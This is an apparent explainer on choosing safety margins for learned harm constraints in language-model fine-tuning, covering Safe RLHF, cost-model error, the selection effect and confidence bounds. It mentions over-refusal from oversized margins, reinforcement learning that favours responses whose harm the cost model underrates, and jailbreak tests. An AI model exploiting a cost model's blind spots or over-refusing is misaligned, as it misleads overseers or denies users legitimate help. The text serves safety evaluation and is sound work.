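# How much safety margin to give a learned constraint when fine-tuning a language model

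## What a learned safety constraint is and why it needs a margin

Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the behaviour of a language model that can already produce fluent text, for instance so that it follows instructions or handles one specialised job. Developers often also want to impose a safety limit, such as a ceiling on how often the model gives harmful help. Nobody can read every response a model might produce, so developers commonly train a second model to score how harmful a response is, and apply the limit to the scores. A *learned constraint* is a safety limit like this one, applied to a quantity that a trained model predicts rather than one that an instrument measures.

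The scores come from a model that makes mistakes, and developers average them over a finite sample of responses, so a fine-tuned model can appear to meet the limit when it does not. Developers usually guard against this by setting a requirement somewhat stricter than the limit. The difference between the two is the *safety margin*.

### Learning from preferences

The standard way to fine-tune a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes it in three steps. First, the model learns to imitate good example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives a higher numerical reward to the kind of answer people prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language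 model so that its answers earn high rewards. The language model being adjusted is called the *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses.

High reward and good text can come apart. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, lists what happens when the optimization goes too far: repeated text, sudden switches of language, mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a wildly wrong answer. To prevent this, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from the previous stage, the *reference model*, and charge the policy for moving away from it. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response, the algorithm maximizes

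$$R(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the drift penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses about $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026.

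The drift penalty keeps the policy recognisable. It does not keep it safe, because the reference model may be harmful to begin with.

### Turning comparisons into a cost

A *cost model* is the counterpart of the reward model for harm: it scores a response, and higher is worse. Developers train it from pairs too, except that the person comparing two responses now marks the more harmful one. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model:

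$$P(A \text{ judged more harmful than } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(A)-C(B))}}$$

where $C$ is the cost. Equal costs give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the cost model until the judgements that people actually made are as probable as possible under the formula. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to theories of discrete choice, which economists and psychologists built to explain, among other things, how people choose between ways of travelling to work. Those theories assume that a person perceives each option's value with some random noise. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula above comes out exactly.

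The comparison probabilities depend only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost leaves them unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank responses but cannot determine where zero lies. Zeng and colleagues note that the scores become unique only once somebody fixes the score of one reference option. This hardly matters for a reward model, since the response with the highest reward remains the highest after any shift, but a limit such as "cost at most 0" has no meaning until the zero point is fixed.

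In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set the missing zero point with a second kind of label. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or harmful, and could mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses for harmlessness and, separately, for helpfulness. Training treats each safe-or-harmful label as an extra comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is 0, so harmful responses should score above 0 and safe ones below. A positive cost then means that a response is probably harmful, and by the same formula a cost of −3 means about a 5% chance that it is harmful.

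Later work does not always keep these labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor method, HC-RLHF, whose cost model learns from comparisons alone. The paper's plots still put the line between harmful and harmless at 0, although nothing in the comparisons ties 0 to that line. Anyone who adopts a limit from a published cost model should first find out how the model's developers set its zero point.

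### The Safe RLHF problem and its multiplier

With a reward model and a cost model in hand, the natural demand is that every response to every prompt should cost at most 0. Dai and colleagues wrote that problem down and then set it aside. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give the reason: a neural network would have to keep the cost of every possible response below the limit, which is very hard to train for. The workable version limits the average instead, though an average can hide rare harms:

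$$\text{maximize the expected reward, minus the drift penalty,}$$
$$\text{subject to}\quad \text{expected cost}\le\text{limit}$$

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this formulation as the standard objective for constrained RLHF and reuses the 2023 cost model.

To solve it, the algorithm trains the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where the *multiplier* $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets how much helpfulness is needed to offset a unit of harm. Training alternates between updating the policy for the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ by comparing a running average of recent costs with the limit. While the average is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm is penalized more heavily. Once the average drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the policy can go back to pursuing reward. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) warn in *Provable Last-Iterate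 Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that this alternation can oscillate. This is a problem because developers deploy the model from the last step, not an average over steps.

Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 and above, and of 0.5 and below, improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the moving multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. Over three rounds of training, starting from the small open model Alpaca-7B, the share of responses that crowdworkers called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Many of the test prompts were designed around the harm categories or were deliberate attacks on the model, so neither percentage estimates how often the models would do harm in ordinary use.

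A margin is necessary because, if the limit has any effect, the ideal solution uses up the whole allowance. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which applies the same objective to steer a frozen model. They interpret the multiplier $\lambda$ as a shadow price, the economist's term for the rate at which the best achievable result would improve if the limit were loosened. They prove that raising this price never raises the expected cost of the best policy, and that whenever the best price is above zero, that policy's expected cost equals the limit.

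In practice, the policy ends up with its estimated cost at the limit. If the estimate is slightly low, the true cost exceeds the limit by the size of the error. If the estimates are too low as often as they are too high, a procedure with no margin breaks the limit about half the time, even if it works perfectly in every other respect.

### The margin, and how it differs from the limit

The margin enters through one inequality:

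$$\text{estimated cost}+\text{margin}\le\text{limit}$$

Dai and colleagues already had such a term, a constant $d$ that their constraint adds to the expected cost before comparing the sum with 0. They set $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so in those later rounds the policy had to bring its average cost down to −3. The slides for their conference talk, *Safe RLHF* (2024), describe $d$ as a setting for overshooting the constraint, so it acts as a margin even though they don't call it one.

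HC-RLHF computes the margin instead of choosing it by hand. It multiplies the spread of the costs by a factor that depends on the amount of data and on how sure the developer wants to be. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model under five cost limits, from 0 down to −12, and checked the average cost on a large separate dataset. Safe RLHF without a margin met the three looser limits but not those at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. The researchers ran the comparison only once, and they checked the policies with the same cost model that guided the training. The result suggests that a policy can miss a strict limit even by that model's scores, but it doesn't measure how much real harm either policy did.

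A margin is *too small* if the model that passes still actually breaks the limit. It is *too large* if it rules out models that would have met the limit and served users better. A model trained with too large a margin typically refuses harmless requests (over-refusal) or fails to learn the task it was fine-tuned for.

The limit expresses a judgement about how much harm is acceptable in return for what the model offers, and no amount of data can settle it. The margin allows for error in the estimates. With unlimited data and a perfect cost model, the right margin would be zero, but the limit would stay the same. A setting such as $d=3$ combines the two, so someone who later finds a threshold of −3 in a configuration file cannot know whether the team wanted a safer model or distrusted its estimates. It is better to record the limit and the margin separately. Then, when more labelled data arrive,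 the team can shrink the margin without appearing to relax its standards.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. Some writers call the margin "slack", although in optimization that word often means loosening a constraint, and a safety margin tightens it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses "constraint margin" for the distance between the policy's current cost and the limit. Lambert describes another use, in reward model training, where a margin is how far apart the scores of two responses should be.

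### An example: 18 harmful responses in 3,000

Suppose a team has fine-tuned an assistant and decided that at most 1% of its responses may be harmful. The team collects one response to each of 3,000 prompts from its *held-out data*, which it has not used for training or for any other decision. People label 18 of the responses (0.6%) as harmful, and the limit would have allowed 30. Can the team release the model?

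If we label each harmful response 1 and each harmless response 0, the *mean* of the 3,000 labels is the observed harm rate, 0.006. The *standard deviation* measures how widely individual labels scatter around that mean. It is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean, here $\sqrt{0.006\times0.994}\approx0.077$. The mean of 3,000 labels varies far less from one sample to the next than a single label does.

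A *quantile* is a cut-off that a given share of the values does not exceed. It is useful for costs but not very informative for labels that are all 0 or 1. If the cost model scores the same 3,000 responses, the 99% quantile is roughly the 2,970th-lowest score. Requiring at most 1% of responses to score above 0 is the same as requiring this quantile to be at most 0.

The example also involves two percentages that are easy to confuse. The *tolerance*, $\alpha$, is the share of responses that may be harmful, which is 1% here. It equals the team's limit because that limit is also a harm rate. The *failure probability*, $\delta$, is the chance the team accepts of approving a model whose true harm rate is above 1% because of a lucky draw of held-out prompts. If $\delta$ is 5% and the team tests a hundred models that all break the limit, it should expect to approve at most five. The team would need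 a safer model to meet a lower $\alpha$, but could meet a lower $\delta$ with stronger evidence about the same model. The HC-RLHF paper by Chittepu and colleagues uses different symbols for the two quantities but calls both "tolerance", so readers have to check which symbol is meant.

The estimate is 0.6% and the limit is 1%, so the team may release the model if the required margin is at most 0.4 percentage points, or 12 responses in 3,000.

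## Which errors the margin has to cover

The team with 18 harmful responses in 3,000 had room for a margin of 0.4 percentage points. Whether that is enough depends on how far the harm rate users encounter could exceed the 0.6% estimate.

In that example people labelled every response. Suppose instead that a cost model does the labelling, and that the team counts a response as harmful when it scores above 0. The gap between the true harm rate in use and the estimate then splits into three parts:

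$$h_{\text{new}}-\hat s=\underbrace{(h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}})}_{\text{prompt change}}+\underbrace{(h_{\text{old}}-s)}_{\text{model error}}+\underbrace{(s-\hat s)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

Here $\hat s$ is the share of sampled responses that the cost model flags, and $s$ is the share it would flag in an unlimited sample. The true harm rate is $h_{\text{old}}$ on the prompts the team tested and $h_{\text{new}}$ on the prompts users send after release.

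A fourth error, the *selection effect*, arises when a team or a training algorithm picks a model because its estimate looks low. It has no term of its own, but it raises the sampling error and model error of the chosen model. Scoring more responses with the same cost model shrinks only the sampling error, $s-\hat s$.

### Sampling error

A single label in the example has a standard deviation of 0.077. Averaging $n$ independent labels divides this by $\sqrt n$, so the average of 3,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. An estimate can easily be off by twice that, which would use up 0.28 points of the team's 0.4-point margin. Collecting four times as many responses would halve the standard deviation.

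The calculation fails if the responses are not independent. Ten responses to each of 300 prompts give less information than one response to each of 3,000 prompts, because errors in responses to the same prompt tend to be correlated. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) drew eight responses per prompt in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, so they estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

### Model error

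A cost model can miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses it passes. Together they determine the flagged share:

$$s=\text{sensitivity}\times h_{\text{old}}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-h_{\text{old}})$$

If the cost model catches 60% of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one, a flagged share of 0.6% means a true harm rate of 1%, which leaves the team no margin. If it catches every harmful response but also flags 0.5% of harmless ones, the same flagged share means a true harm rate of about 0.1%. The team can't distinguish these cases by scoring more responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's detection and false-alarm rates on a set that both people and the judge have labelled, then using them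 to correct the flagged share.

In practice, learned judges make mistakes in both directions, passing harmful responses and flagging harmless ones. Lee and colleagues examined Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev passed 30 with high confidence, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) report the opposite fault in the Safe RLHF cost model. It passed only 230 of 1,000 responses from their own fine-tuned model, although human experts had confirmed at least 842 as safe. It flagged at least 625 harmless responses. Pandit and colleagues were promoting a rival cost model and used their own test prompts, but a gap of this size would cause over-refusal even without a margin.

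A second automated judge is a weak check on the first. Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier, missed 15 of the 30 responses that Jev had missed. If their errors were independent, it would have missed about 3. In a later audit, human annotators marked 10 responses as harmful that Jev had confidently passed, and two frontier language models caught only one of them. But the two annotators often disagreed, and none of the 10 was marked harmful by both. Some of the apparent model error is therefore disagreement about what counts as harm, which a team has to settle in its labelling rules.

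Human labels on the fine-tuned model's own responses detect model error directly, but they must include responses that the cost model passed. Nearly all of those are harmless, so finding errors by labelling them at random is expensive. Lee and colleagues grouped responses by the verdicts of two judges, labelled some from each group, and reweighted the results to match the full pool. Labels collected for an older model are a poor substitute. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between calibration and test responses can add bias that the paper's own diagnostics would miss.

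More comparisons reduce the part of model error that comes from limited data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives confidence intervals for learned scores when some annotators are less reliable than others. These intervals narrow as comparisons accumulate. But they assume that the true score is a weighted sum of known features, so they do not cover error from that assumption being wrong.

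### Where zero lies

Comparisons leave the zero point of a cost model open, and the freedom is greater than a single shift of the whole scale. People compare responses to the same prompt, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, training cannot detect a constant that differs from prompt to prompt:

$$\tilde C(x,y)=C(x,y)+b(x)$$

The costs $\tilde C$ and $C$ predict every comparison equally well for any $b$. A cost model could therefore score medical answers 2 points too low and coding answers 1 point too high, and still rank the answers to every prompt correctly. The average cost a team compares with its limit would include the average of $b$.

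It may also be impossible to fit the comparisons with any score. If most people judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no scores can reproduce all three majorities. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that an exact fit exists only when such cycles cancel out. Even a score that fits exactly can measure the wrong thing, because a habitual preference for concise answers or familiar formats fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

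Separate safe-or-harmful labels, such as those used in Safe RLHF, set the zero point that comparisons alone leave undefined. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh these labels. $k$ responses give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, and each comparison between two harmless responses raises the score of the slightly worse one. In their example with five responses, one that people labelled safe ends up with a score above 0.

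The errors depend partly on how the training loss weights the labels. The loss that Dai and colleagues published counts a response's label once for every pair the response belongs to. Suppose the highest-scoring safe response has a score above 0. Each comparison with a safer response pushes the score up with a force of at most ½, while the label pushes it down with a force of more than ½. If each response had its own adjustable score, training would bring this one back below 0. This isn't guaranteed in a neural network, because all responses share its parameters, and a team that counts each label only once loses the protection altogether.

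A simple test is to have people label responses that score close to 0. About half should be harmful. The team should run the test separately for each major topic, because $b$ may differ between them.

### Costs with a heavy tail

A learned cost can have correct rankings and a correct zero but still have the wrong average. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, study heavy-tailed costs, where a few very bad cases account for much of the average. They argue that Bradley–Terry training produces a roughly symmetric spread of scores and so underestimates the expected cost.

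Under the formula, a cost difference of 5 gives people a 99.3% chance of picking out the worse option, and a difference of 10 gives them a 99.995% chance. A realistic number of comparisons can hardly distinguish the two, so the data contain little information about how bad the worst cases are.

The proposed remedy changes how the cost model learns from unsafe examples. Ordinary training pushes their cost above 0. Li and colleagues push it above a positive number $\delta$, the upper edge of what they call a dead zone, by using the loss

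$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-\delta)}}$$

(This $\delta$ is unrelated to the failure probability.) They add a term that rewards variation among the scores. While the policy trains, they collect fresh labels on its behaviour, update the cost model, and adjust $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe cases matches the labelled share. They prove that the dead zone gives every unsafe example a higher cost than ordinary training would after the same number of steps. Almost any upward push on unsafe scores would do this, so the experiments, rather than the proof, have to establish that the learned tail has the right shape.

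The main tests used simulated robots, for which the true cost is known. With standard Bradley–Terry training, the policy exceeded the true limit in five of six tasks and stayed within it in one walking task. The results for three navigation tasks show how poorly the learned cost indicated these violations. All the learned costs below have a limit of 0.

| Task | True limit | Standard: learned cost | Standard: true cost | With the remedy: true cost |
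|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 0.12 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 1.62 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | −0.51 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

Accuracy did not reveal the problem either. On Button, the standard cost model classified 82% of cases correctly and the improved one 80%. Without the fresh labels, the improved method's true cost on Goal was 22.70, again over the limit. Li and colleagues also trained the standard method against stricter limits of 18, 15 and 10. These hand-set margins lowered the true cost, but with a worse trade-off against reward.

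It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. A robot's costs have a heavy tail because one collision tends to lead to others, and a single chat response has no such chain of events. The paper by Li and colleagues includes a small test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, in which an AI judge preferred the new method for harmlessness, but the test had no true cost to compare with. The robot tests also used noiseless labels, which a program generated from the true cost. For a language model, the problem is most plausible when the limit applies to average severity. A limit on the share of harmful responses has no such tail to underestimate, because it counts a mild harm and a catastrophic one equally.

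### The selection effect

Even if a team's estimates are right on average for every candidate model, the estimate for the candidate it chooses will tend to be too low. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and described it for decisions in general.

The proof is short. Let candidate $i$ have true cost $\mu_i$ and estimate $V_i=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. The team picks the candidate $i^*$ with the lowest estimate. Let $j$ be the candidate that is truly safest. By the choice of $i^*$, $V_{i^*}\le V_j$, and by the choice of $j$, $\mu_j\le\mu_{i^*}$. Taking averages gives

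$$E[V_{i^*}]\;\le\;E[V_j]=\mu_j\;\le\;E[\mu_{i^*}]$$

On average, the chosen candidate therefore looks safer than it really is, or just as safe if the errors never affect the choice.

The effect grows with the number of candidates. If the estimates for 100 equally harmful candidates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the lowest estimate is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The figure is 0.85 for three candidates, 1.5 for ten, and 3.2 for a thousand.

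If 100 candidates all had a true harm rate of exactly 1%, and the team tested each on a separate set of 3,000 prompts, each estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points, and the lowest estimate would be about 0.54%. The team's 18 harmful responses, a rate of 0.6%, are therefore good evidence that the model's true rate is below 1% if the team chose the model before testing, but almost no evidence if the team chose it for having the lowest rate among 100 candidates.

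Real choices between candidates are usually less extreme. When candidates differ in true harm, the error has less influence on which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper, report that with three candidates spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, not to the 0.22 given in the original paper. Errors that candidates share also cancel out of the comparison. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, for instance because the team tested every candidate on the same prompts, the 2.5 falls to 1.25.

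Smith and Winkler use a Bayesian correction that shrinks each estimate towards what the team expected beforehand, and shrinks noisy estimates more. A simpler method is to choose an option using one set of data and estimate its value using another. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections and finds that cross-fitting, which rotates the data between these two roles, works best when the options are similar.

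Testing on fresh prompts removes the effect of chance in which prompts were drawn, but a second kind of selection remains if the same cost model scores the new responses. Reinforcement learning searches a vast number of possible responses for ones with high reward and low estimated cost, so it favours those whose harm the cost model underestimates. An error rate measured on ordinary responses can therefore be far lower than the rate on responses an optimizer picks. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a margin covering about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of optimized decisions.

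Training does not always increase the harm that the cost model misses. When Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability as the reward, a separate classifier found that harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts in the main run. Detectable harm fell faster, so undetected harm became a larger share of the remaining harm. When they rounded the same probability to a yes-or-no reward, undetected harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. The human audit found that the separate classifier greatly overstated undetected harm, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. The cost model's miss rate before training therefore cannot be assumed to hold afterwards.

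### A change in prompts

A harm rate is an average over prompts, so it changes when the mix of prompts changes, even if the model does not. Suppose 90% of the test prompts are everyday requests with a harm rate of 0.2%, and 10% are health questions with a rate of 4.2%. The overall rate is 0.6%. If health questions make up 25% of prompts after release, the overall rate rises to 1.2%, which is over the limit.

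Testing on unlimited old prompts would eliminate the sampling error and give the team the exact rate for those prompts, 0.6%, but the rate in use would still be 1.2%. A statistical guarantee for the margin covers further prompts drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Extending it to a new mix of topics requires an extra assumption, for example that the rate within each topic stays the same and the team knows each topic's new share.

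Undetected harm can rise much more on some topics than on others. In the runs with a yes-or-no reward, Lee and colleagues found that it rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 on the rest. They looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and a second classifier did not confirm it.

Reweighting by topic fails when users send a kind of prompt that the old data did not contain, such as jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Pandit and colleagues gave a Safe RLHF model 500 ordinary prompts and 120 jailbreaks that it had not seen before. Its answers to the ordinary prompts clustered at low cost and high reward, but their cost model rated 98 of its answers to the jailbreaks unsafe. A margin large enough to cover that change would rule out almost any useful model, so a team fine-tuning a model needs to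 include jailbreaks in its test data and label a fresh sample of real prompts after release.

| Error | Symptom | Data that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The estimate moves from one sample of responses to the next | More responses to prompts of the same kind, scored by the same cost model |
| Model error | Scores and human verdicts disagree, often in one direction | Human labels on the fine-tuned model's responses, including those the cost model passed |
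| Selection effect | The chosen model looks worse on new data than on the data used to choose it | Human labels on responses to prompts that played no part in training or selection |
| Prompt change | Topics or harm rates in use drift away from those in the test | Human labels on responses to prompts collected after release |

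## Setting aside data for a final test: confidence bounds

Before training starts, the team should set aside a random sample of prompts and write down the rule that will decide whether the finished model passes. Nobody may then use these prompts to train the policy or the cost model, to choose between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), or to tune a setting. Any such use brings back the selection effect and tends to make the final estimate too low.

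Under this rule, the model passes if an *upper confidence bound* on its harm rate is at or below the limit. The team calculates the bound from the test results, using a formula for which the bound falls below the true harm rate in at most a share $\delta$ of all possible samples. The margin is the distance from the estimated harm rate up to the bound. The team should settle the limit, $\delta$, the number of prompts, the labelling rules and the formula in advance. Different formulas can give different answers for the same results, as they do for the 18 harmful responses in 3,000, so a team that chooses the formula afterwards can choose one that gives the answer it wants.

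### Three upper bounds

The three bounds below all assume that the team drew its prompts independently from the mix it cares about and took one response to each, but their other assumptions differ.

*Hoeffding's inequality* needs only a known range. If every value lies between $a$ and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{true mean}\;\le\;\text{sample mean}+(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

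Labels of 0 and 1 have a range of 1. With 3,000 labels and $\delta=5\%$, the added term is $\sqrt{2.996/6000}\approx0.022$, or 2.2 percentage points. The bound is then 2.8%, and the model fails. It would have failed even with no harmful responses, because passing would still require about 15,000 prompts. The margin is so wide because the formula uses nothing about the data except their range, so it must hold even for a model that does harm half the time, whose labels have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.077.

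*Student's t bound* uses the observed spread:

$$\text{sample mean}+t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the labels, and $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is a quantile of Student's *t* distribution, about 1.645 in this case. The margin is 0.23 points and the bound is 0.83%, so the model passes. The formula assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is roughly true for large samples but less accurate when harms are rare. With 3,000 prompts, a model passes the *t* bound if it gives at most 22 harmful responses. A model with a true harm rate of exactly 1% therefore passes about 8% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. If the sample contains no harmful responses, $s$ is zero and so is the bound, even though the true harm rate may be above zero.

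The *exact binomial bound*, which Clopper and Pearson devised, works only for yes-or-no labels but needs no approximation. The idea is to raise a hypothetical harm rate $p$ until a result as low as the observed one would occur only a share $\delta$ of the time. For $k$ harmful responses in $n$, the bound is the $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta$$

For 18 in 3,000, $p$ is 0.89%. The margin is 0.29 points, which is less than the 0.4 available, and the model passes.

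| Bound | Further assumption | Margin (points) | Bound | Result at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Values lie in a known range | 2.23 | 2.83% | Fail |
| Student *t* | Sample mean is roughly normal | 0.23 | 0.83% | Pass |
| Exact binomial | Labels are 0 or 1 | 0.29 | 0.89% | Pass |

A team with human labels of safe or harmful has no reason to use any bound other than the exact one. Before the test, the team can convert the rule into a maximum count of 20 harmful responses in 3,000. A model with a true rate of 1% passes about 3.5% of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.6% passes about 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of such models would fail even though they meet the limit.

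The exact bound doesn't apply to an average of cost scores, and choosing a bound is harder there. Suppose 4,000 costs lie between −20 and 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and $\delta$ is 10%. Hoeffding's margin is 0.68 and the *t* margin is 0.08. Hoeffding's bound requires a fixed range, which cost scores don't naturally have, so a team that uses it has to clip them, and clipping hides how bad the worst responses are. The *t* margin is too small when very high costs are rare enough to be missing from the sample, because the sample then understates the spread.

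### When the test finds no harm

If none of $n$ responses is harmful, the equation for the exact bound reduces to $(1-p)^n=\delta$. At 95% confidence the solution is very close to $3/n$, because $\ln 20\approx3$. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. If none of 3,000 responses is harmful, we can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most 0.1%, whereas 300 responses would only support a bound of 1%.

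A team with a 1% limit could therefore label less by testing 299 prompts and requiring no harmful responses. This test would be just as strict for unsafe models, but safe models would fail it much more often. A model with a true harm rate of 0.6% would pass only 17% of the time, compared with 73% for the test with 3,000 prompts.

### Testing more than one model

Now suppose the 18 harmful responses came from the best of 20 checkpoints, all tested on the same 3,000 prompts. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a checkpoint that breaks the limit, so the chance of at least one wrong approval could be far higher than 5%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides $\delta$ by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% per test here. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any wrong approval across the 20 tests is at most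 5%, no matter how strongly the results are correlated.

At $\delta=0.25\%$ the exact bound for 18 in 3,000 rises to 1.12%, and the model fails. A checkpoint can now give at most 15 harmful responses and still pass, down from 20, so one with a true rate of 0.6% has a 29% chance of passing. The correction grows slowly with the number of tests, and for 1,000 checkpoints the bound would be about 1.4%. It is usually more efficient to choose the checkpoint with other data and test only that one on the held-out prompts, which needs no correction.

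Teams are more often tempted to retrain after a failure and repeat the same test. The same correction can cover this if the team fixes the maximum number of attempts beforehand, learns only "pass" or "fail" each time, and stops at the first pass. A fifth attempt then happens only after four failures, and the held-out data influence the fifth model only through those four results. If the team reads the failing responses and trains against them, the data influence the next model more directly, so none of the formulas applies and the team needs fresh prompts for the next test.

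Testing one model against several limits is different. Suppose the model must meet a separate limit for each category of harm. A model that breaks one of these limits can be approved only if it passes the test for that limit, and the chance of that is already at most $\delta$.

Splitting the data leaves less for each purpose, and correcting for many tests makes it harder for a good policy to pass. *SNPL* (2025) addresses these drawbacks with a method that uses the whole dataset both to choose a policy and to certify it. The method relies on algorithmic stability, which means limiting how much the chosen policy depends on any single data point. The paper applies it to personalized text messages. Whether it would help with a language model, where prompts are cheap and human labels expensive, is an open question.

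### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built the final test into the definition of a learning algorithm. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$P\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta$$

where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the solution that the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour. For a safety limit, $g$ is the true cost minus the limit. The user chooses $g$ and $\delta$, and the designer has to make sure that the algorithm satisfies the inequality.

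The usual design has two stages. *Candidate selection* uses one part of the data to find a solution that performs well and seems likely to pass the *safety test*. The safety test then uses the rest of the data to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

Because the safety test uses separate data, the guarantee holds however the candidate was chosen. Poor candidate selection only makes candidates fail the test more often. The University of Massachusetts tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* shows how to avoid some of these failures. Candidate selection predicts the result of the safety test from the mean and spread on its own data and the size of the test set. The prediction tends to be overconfident when performance and safety conflict, so the tutorial doubles the margin at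 this stage, which it calls a hack. A companion page, *Safety Test*, puts 40% of the data into candidate selection and 60% into the test, and calls the split arbitrary.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm could adjust the rule for how much insulin a patient injects before a meal, under the constraint that episodes of low blood sugar must not become more common. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, whose reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, often chose rules that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improved rules from one to five months of data. A penalty in the objective affects which rule the algorithm chooses, but the algorithm can still choose a harmful rule if its estimated performance is too high by chance.

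Returning "no solution found" is safe only if there is something safe to fall back on. In the diabetes example, that was the patient's existing rule. A team fine-tuning a language model would normally fall back on the reference model, which may itself exceed the limit. The option also allows a useless algorithm to satisfy the guarantee. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" is Seldonian. A team comparing Seldonian algorithms therefore needs to know how often each one returns a model, and how good that model is.

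The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure approves an unsafe model. It does not mean that an approved model has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose a team produces 100 models, 90 with true rates just over the 1% limit and 10 with a true rate of 0.6%. The exact test with 3,000 prompts would approve about three of the 90 and seven of the 10, so about three in ten approved models would exceed the limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares this high-probability guarantee with conformal guarantees and finds that neither is always stronger.

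### HC-RLHF

HC-RLHF applies the Seldonian design to Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues split the prompts into a training set and a test set, and fine-tune the policy under the constraint

$$\text{average cost}+K(\delta)\,S\;\le\;\text{limit}$$

$$K(\delta)=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

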